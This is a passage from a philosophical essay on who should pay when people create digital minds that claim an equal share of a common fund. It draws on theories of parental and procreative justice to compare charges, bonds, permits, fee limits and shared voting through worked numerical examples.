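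- If its initial prospects are negative anyway, they must compensate it.

A being's initial life prospects are the futures open to it when it first acquires moral standing, weighted by their probability. A life scores zero if living it is exactly as good for the being as not existing. Suppose a mind has an 80% chance of a life worth 10 and a 20% chance of a life worth −50. The average is −2, so nobody should make this mind, and anyone who does owes it compensation. Vallentyne doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, except that 0% is and 100% isn't, and he admits that a lot depends on this.

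Most people think parents owe their children far more. Vallentyne replies that if creators owed every child a decent life, people who could offer only a poor life that was still worth living would wrong their child by having it, even though the child would be better off existing. If parents owed their children the best they could manage, rich children would have more valuable rights than poor ones, which an egalitarian shouldn't accept. This second argument is weaker because, as Vallentyne partly concedes, it wouldn't matter if rich children could claim more from their parents, as long as poor children could claim correspondingly more from everyone else.

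Creators' duties to their neighbours are more demanding. Creators must ensure that their offspring do not leave others worse off, either by violating people's rights or by starting life with below-average prospects and needing help that others must provide or go without themselves. If they do, the creators owe compensation in proportion to how much they contributed to the risk.

Vallentyne's main argument for this view resembles the fund example. In it, someone clones millions of people whose lives are barely worth living. The clones have the same right to equality as everyone else, so meeting their claims would impoverish the whole society. Vallentyne finds it very implausible that anyone is free to do this. The clones shouldn't bear the cost either, so whoever made them should.

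Vallentyne holds creators liable for their effect on other people, whether or not their purpose is selfish, so the lonely resident would owe as much as the profiteer. A creator who made miserable minds because nobody could decently refuse to help them would owe even more, since both the minds and the neighbours could claim compensation. But a super-beneficiary can expect a much better life than average, so on this theory it has no claim to extra help and its creator owes the neighbours nothing for it. It would have a claim on the neighbours' resources only if they had agreed to give resources to whoever benefits most.

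Several other egalitarians think parents should pay. Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, quotes Eric Rakowski's remark that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control." Rakowski concludes that two people who decide to have a child can't require everyone else to accept less than a fair share. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams would let people choose the size of their families, but think the resources for a new child should ideally come out of the parents' share. They compare parents who expect others to contribute with Dworkin's example of someone who cultivates an expensive taste and asks for more resources to satisfy it.

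Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, illustrate this with numbers. Two people share natural resources worth 60 units, so each is entitled to 30. If one of them uses up 20 units, he has 10 left and can't demand half of the remaining 40. If he instead deliberately creates another adult, the newcomer is also entitled to 30 units. The neighbour still has a right to 30, so the creator has to hand over his entire share.

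If the newcomer had instead appeared through natural forces, each of the three would get 20 units. The newcomer therefore gets more because it has a creator whom others can charge. Steiner and Vallentyne's argument would make the resident pay for Birch. It leaves open who should pay for Ash, because they don't settle who should pay for beings that people create unintentionally.

### What the profiteer would have to pay

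Suppose the residents charge the profiteer 10 units for each of the 100 minds and put the money into the fund. The fund then holds 2,000 units, and each of the 200 claimants gets 10. The profiteer collects 600 in fees but spends 200 making the minds and 1,000 on the charge, so the profiteer loses 600.

Compensating the neighbours would take only 495 units, but each mind would then have 5 units while each neighbour had 10. That would discount the minds' claims, even though the creator contributed something. A creator-pays view has to require the creator to contribute enough for both groups to receive full shares.

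A smaller charge would deter the profiteer. At a 60% fee, a charge of 4 units per mind is just enough to make creating even one mind unprofitable. If someone still made 100 minds, perhaps for company, everyone would get 7 units.

| Rule | Profiteer's result from 100 minds | Each neighbour's share | Each mind's share before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge, 60% fee | +95 | 5 | 5 |
| Charge of 4 per mind, 60% fee | −183 | 7 | 7 |
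| Charge of 10 per mind, 60% fee | −600 | 10 | 10 |
| No charge, fee limited to 21% | −100 | 5 | 5 |

Unlike a deterrent discount, the full charge does not have to become harsher as copying gets cheaper. A creator can never collect more from a mind than the mind receives, so a charge equal to a full share removes the profit however cheap minds are to make. The charge works even if the minds love their creator. If each mind kept 1 unit for electricity and handed over the other 9, the creator would receive 900 units after spending 1,200.

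The residents could instead limit how much creators may collect. A limit of 40%, just under the break-even fee for 100 minds, would be too high, because the profiteer could make 40 minds instead and gain about 31 units. The limit would have to be about 21% to make even the first mind unprofitable, or about 2% if the cost of making a mind fell to 0.1 units.

Magnusson gives a reason to limit fees that doesn't depend on deterrence. He is answering Patrick Tomlin, who argues that adults can owe something for their upbringing. Magnusson describes a case like the ones Tomlin relies on, in which a retired pilot airlifts hikers trapped by an avalanche and then bills them. The bill seems reasonable because the hikers needed rescuing and she couldn't ask them first. But nobody was responsible for the hikers' predicament, whereas parents choose to create a child's needs, partly because they want to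 be the ones who meet them. Magnusson concludes that parents can't ask the child to share the cost.

This applies even more clearly to the profiteer, who wanted the minds to have needs because other people would pay to meet them. The profiteer shouldn't be able to bill the minds for making them. It is less clear who should pay for electricity. If the creator has already paid 10 units into the fund for each mind, it seems fair for the mind to buy its own electricity out of its share, since the creator would otherwise pay twice.

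A limit on fees does not stop a creator who wants no money. Suppose someone wants a cathedral built and makes 100 minds that want it too. Each mind gets 5 units, spends 1 on electricity and gives 4 to the builders. The creator collects nothing, but the neighbours lose 495 units and the cathedral gains 400. With a charge of 10 per mind, the creator would have to spend 1,200 units to raise 900 for the cathedral, and would do better to give the money directly to the builders.

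### Bonds, permits and shared votes

A charge is easier to collect before anyone switches the minds on. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could make a baby every few minutes, and suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or that a government might issue a fixed number of permits.

In the fund example, a bond that covers only needs would be too small. Each mind needs 1 unit of electricity but has a claim to an equal share, so a bond of 1 unit per mind would raise everyone's share only from 5 to 5.5. To bring the share back to 10, the bond has to be 10 units per mind if the residents divide the fund once. If they divide a new fund of 1,000 every year, the creator would have to set aside 200 units per mind to produce 10 a year at 5% interest, or 20,000 for the whole batch.

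Few people could afford such a bond. Vallentyne considers the objection that charging parents is hard on the poor. He replies that people who started with average prospects and became poor through their own choices have no special complaint, while those who started with less are entitled to help that takes this disadvantage into account. His reply depends on the second group getting that help. Without it, a bond would let a rich profiteer make minds for amusement but stop a poor, lonely person from making one for company.

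Permits could avoid this if the residents gave them out by lottery. The neighbours would also know in advance how much they could lose. If the residents issued five permits, each good for one mind, and required no bond, everyone's share would fall to about 9.5 units and no further. But a quota also prevents the creation of some minds that would have left the neighbours no worse off, because their creators would gladly have paid for them.

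Neither a charge nor a bond protects the vote. A creator would have to pay another 990 units in charges for the 99 loyal minds needed for a majority, but the fund would grow to 1,990 units, and the creator and the minds could vote to keep all of it.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who could duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. If one resident made 99 copies, each member of the group would have a hundredth of a vote. But this weakens the copies' political claims. A rich creator can buy every new mind a full share of the fund, but has only one vote to give away, and so can't give a full vote to each of two or more new minds. This hardly matters if the copies all agree. If they come to disagree with their creator and with one another, each has lost nearly all its say in how the residents govern it.

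Permits are better in this respect because a society that admits only a few new minds at a time can give each of them a full vote. Ten new minds and their creator would hold 11 of 110 votes, giving them some influence but far from control.

### When the creator cannot pay

Suppose the profiteer started with 500 units and spent 200 on making 100 minds, so can pay only 300 of the 1,000 units due. The fund now holds 1,300 units. The residents could divide it equally, giving each of the 200 claimants 6.5 units, or they could keep 10 units each and leave each mind with 3. Taking the profiteer's own 10 units as well would give each mind only another 0.1.

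If the minds get 3 units each, the discount returns, because they receive less than a third of what the residents do when their creator runs out of money. Steiner and Vallentyne reject this outcome. They hold that people keep their right to a fair share even if their creators fail to provide it, and that everyone else must make up the difference if the creators can't be made to. In the fund example, this suggests 6.5 units each, which leaves every neighbour and every mind 3.5 units short.

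The neighbours might prefer to allow for different needs. If a resident needs 6 units to live and a mind needs 1, they could cover those needs first and divide the remaining 600 units equally, which would give each resident 9 units and each mind 4. The minds would still get less, but because they need less, and the same would apply to minds that nobody had made for profit.

The residents don't have to underpay the minds to discourage this profiteer. With equal shares of 6.5, the profiteer collects 390 units in fees but has spent 500 and lost 3.5 from their own share, for a net loss of about 114. If the minds had cost only 0.1 units each, the profiteer would gain about 77. The residents could then seize the fees, but the fees come out of the minds' shares, so keeping them as compensation would make the minds pay for their own creation. It would be better to abolish the fee and let the minds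 keep the money.

A bond would have prevented most of the trouble. Each mind would have cost 12 units, 2 to make it and 10 for its bond, so a profiteer with 500 units could have afforded 41 minds. The fund would have held 1,410 units for 141 claimants, and each would have received 10.

A bond can't help with minds that people make by accident or in secret. For accidents, the residents could require insurance. The technician's employer could insure against someone leaving a test running over a weekend, and the insurer would have a reason to check how often that happened. Vallentyne thinks people who permissibly risk violating others' rights should still compensate the victims if the harm occurs, and a company that runs risky tests seems to be in much the same position.

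Insurance is less useful for deliberate creation. An insurer that had to cover whatever the profiteer couldn't pay would demand security for most of the 1,000 units beforehand, which amounts to requiring a bond.

All creators could also pay into a common pool that covers those who default. If one creator in twenty left 700 units unpaid on a batch of 100 minds, a levy of 35 units per batch, or 0.35 units per mind, would cover the loss. But creators would soon learn to set up companies with few assets, collect what they could and let the companies fail. If half of them did this, the levy would have to rise to 350 units per batch, and honest creators would subsidise dishonest ones. A pool therefore works best as a supplement to bonds.

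### Do the neighbours owe something too?

Casal and Williams call the view that parents should bear these costs Parental Provision. Olsaretti rejects it, using Steiner and Vallentyne's example and adding another generation. A parent has a child, who later has a child of their own, while a neighbour has no children. If they divide the 60 units under each view, the results are:

| | Neighbour | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
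|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the cost | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Each parent provides | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

She objects that under Parental Provision, people would ideally have a claim to a fair share only against their own parents, and wouldn't owe fair shares to their fellow citizens. Someone without children wouldn't even have to leave resources for future generations. Neighbours would help only when parents couldn't provide a fair share, and under Parental Provision this would be an injustice to the neighbours.

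A created mind would have good reason to worry if its only claim were against the profiteer, because it would depend for everything on someone who also owned the machine it ran on. But the charge can go into the common fund, and the mind can claim its share from the fund as any resident does. Vallentyne's 2002 theory is similar, because everyone owes the newcomer equal treatment and the creator owes everyone else compensation. Olsaretti could reply that neighbours who always get their money back aren't really sharing anything. That may be true, but it wouldn't make the mind any less secure.

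Olsaretti's other objection is that most income and wealth comes from cooperation, which depends on somebody raising the next generation of workers. When non-parents complain that other people's children have reduced their share, they are comparing it with a larger share that also depended on other people's children. She thinks they should compare it with what they would have if they got neither the benefits nor the costs of children. They would then be much poorer, so parents rarely leave them worse off overall.

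Whether this helps the profiteer depends on where the 1,000 units come from. If they are royalties from an oil field, the fund would be just as large without any created minds, and the neighbours' complaint stands. If they come from taxes on the work of earlier digital minds, residents who have been living on that work have weak grounds to object to digital minds in general, though they could still object to 100 more that add nothing. A reasonable charge would subtract what the new minds contribute. If each added 4 units to the fund, a charge of 6 per mind would keep everyone's share at 10.

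Elford raises a different difficulty for anti-sharing views. A loss caused by someone else's choice isn't always unfair. In his example, Melody likes jazz and her neighbour Matilda likes country music, and each would rather have silence than hear the other's records. If only Melody plays her music, Matilda is worse off than Melody, but Matilda could have played her own. Similarly, if everyone has an equal opportunity to have children, it may not be unfair for people without children to share the cost. Elford doesn't argue that they must share it, but he thinks people who want parents to pay need a further argument about which costs we may impose on one another.

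In the fund example, the first resident to make a single mind gains about 3.8 units. If all 100 residents do the same, each gets a share of 5, collects 3 in fees and has spent 2, which leaves them with 6 units instead of their original 10. Yet anyone who refrained while the others went ahead would have only about 5. All the residents, including those who would like to make minds for profit, therefore have a reason to agree on a charge beforehand. Their opportunities are also unequal in practice, since some can't afford the hardware.

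### Recent arguments about parents

*Children as Public Goods* (Shields, 2025) addresses how much non-parents should contribute if they benefit from other people's children. The usual argument for contributing is the principle of fair play, under which people who enjoy a benefit others have worked to produce should pay a fair share of its cost. Shields argues that the principle covers only the necessary costs of the cheapest version that people could produce without violating anyone's rights. Those costs can include pain relief during childbirth, but not organic cotton baby clothes. If the principle covered more, producers could increase what everyone else owed simply by producing more.

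A strategic creator tries to do this. Suppose the residents benefit from having 20 digital minds run the water supply, and a profiteer makes 100. Fair play might require the residents to accept 20 more claimants, which would reduce everyone's share to about 8.3 units. It wouldn't require them to pay for the other 80, so the profiteer would owe about 667 units to keep everyone's share at that level. Shields recognises that people may have other duties to help when parents can't pay, so the 80 unnecessary minds wouldn't have to go without.

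According to Hodgson (2025), Casal and Williams set a stricter condition in *Parental justice*, where fairness requires non-parents to contribute only if the parents specifically intended to benefit them. On this view, the creator's purpose affects who pays. The profiteer meant to take the neighbours' money, so the neighbours would owe the profiteer nothing even if the minds turned out to be useful. The minds could still claim their shares from the fund, because the condition limits only what the neighbours owe the profiteer.

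Hodgson thinks this debate should not start by assuming that people who freely choose to have children should pay for them unless someone shows otherwise. He argues that being open to praise or blame for a choice is different from being responsible for a cost. If you fall into a temporary coma and a neighbour has to hire a taxi to take your child to school, nobody can blame you, but you should still pay the fare. The technician's employer might likewise have to pay for Ash even if the accident was nobody's fault.

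Following Rawls, Hodgson would first ask what rights and duties a just society should attach to being a parent. Every society needs a new generation, so raising one is partly a public task. But a just society must also keep its population within a range its institutions can support. Within that range, citizens may decide democratically how fast the population should grow, and may raise or lower the cost of having children accordingly. Hodgson objects to leaving the matter entirely to individuals, partly because someone who has eight children then has far more influence over population size than someone who has none.

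Society's need for a new generation gives little support to strategic creation, since a society can replace its population without 100 minds that somebody made to collect fees. If citizens may make it more expensive to have an extra child, they may presumably make it more expensive to create an extra mind. If they wanted more companions, they might charge creators less for companions than for minds made for profit.

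Hodgson also thinks the rules for parents must be defensible against objections from everyone they affect, starting with children. Created minds could object to a rule that let people create them first and pay for them later, because they might be left with 3 units if the money ran out.
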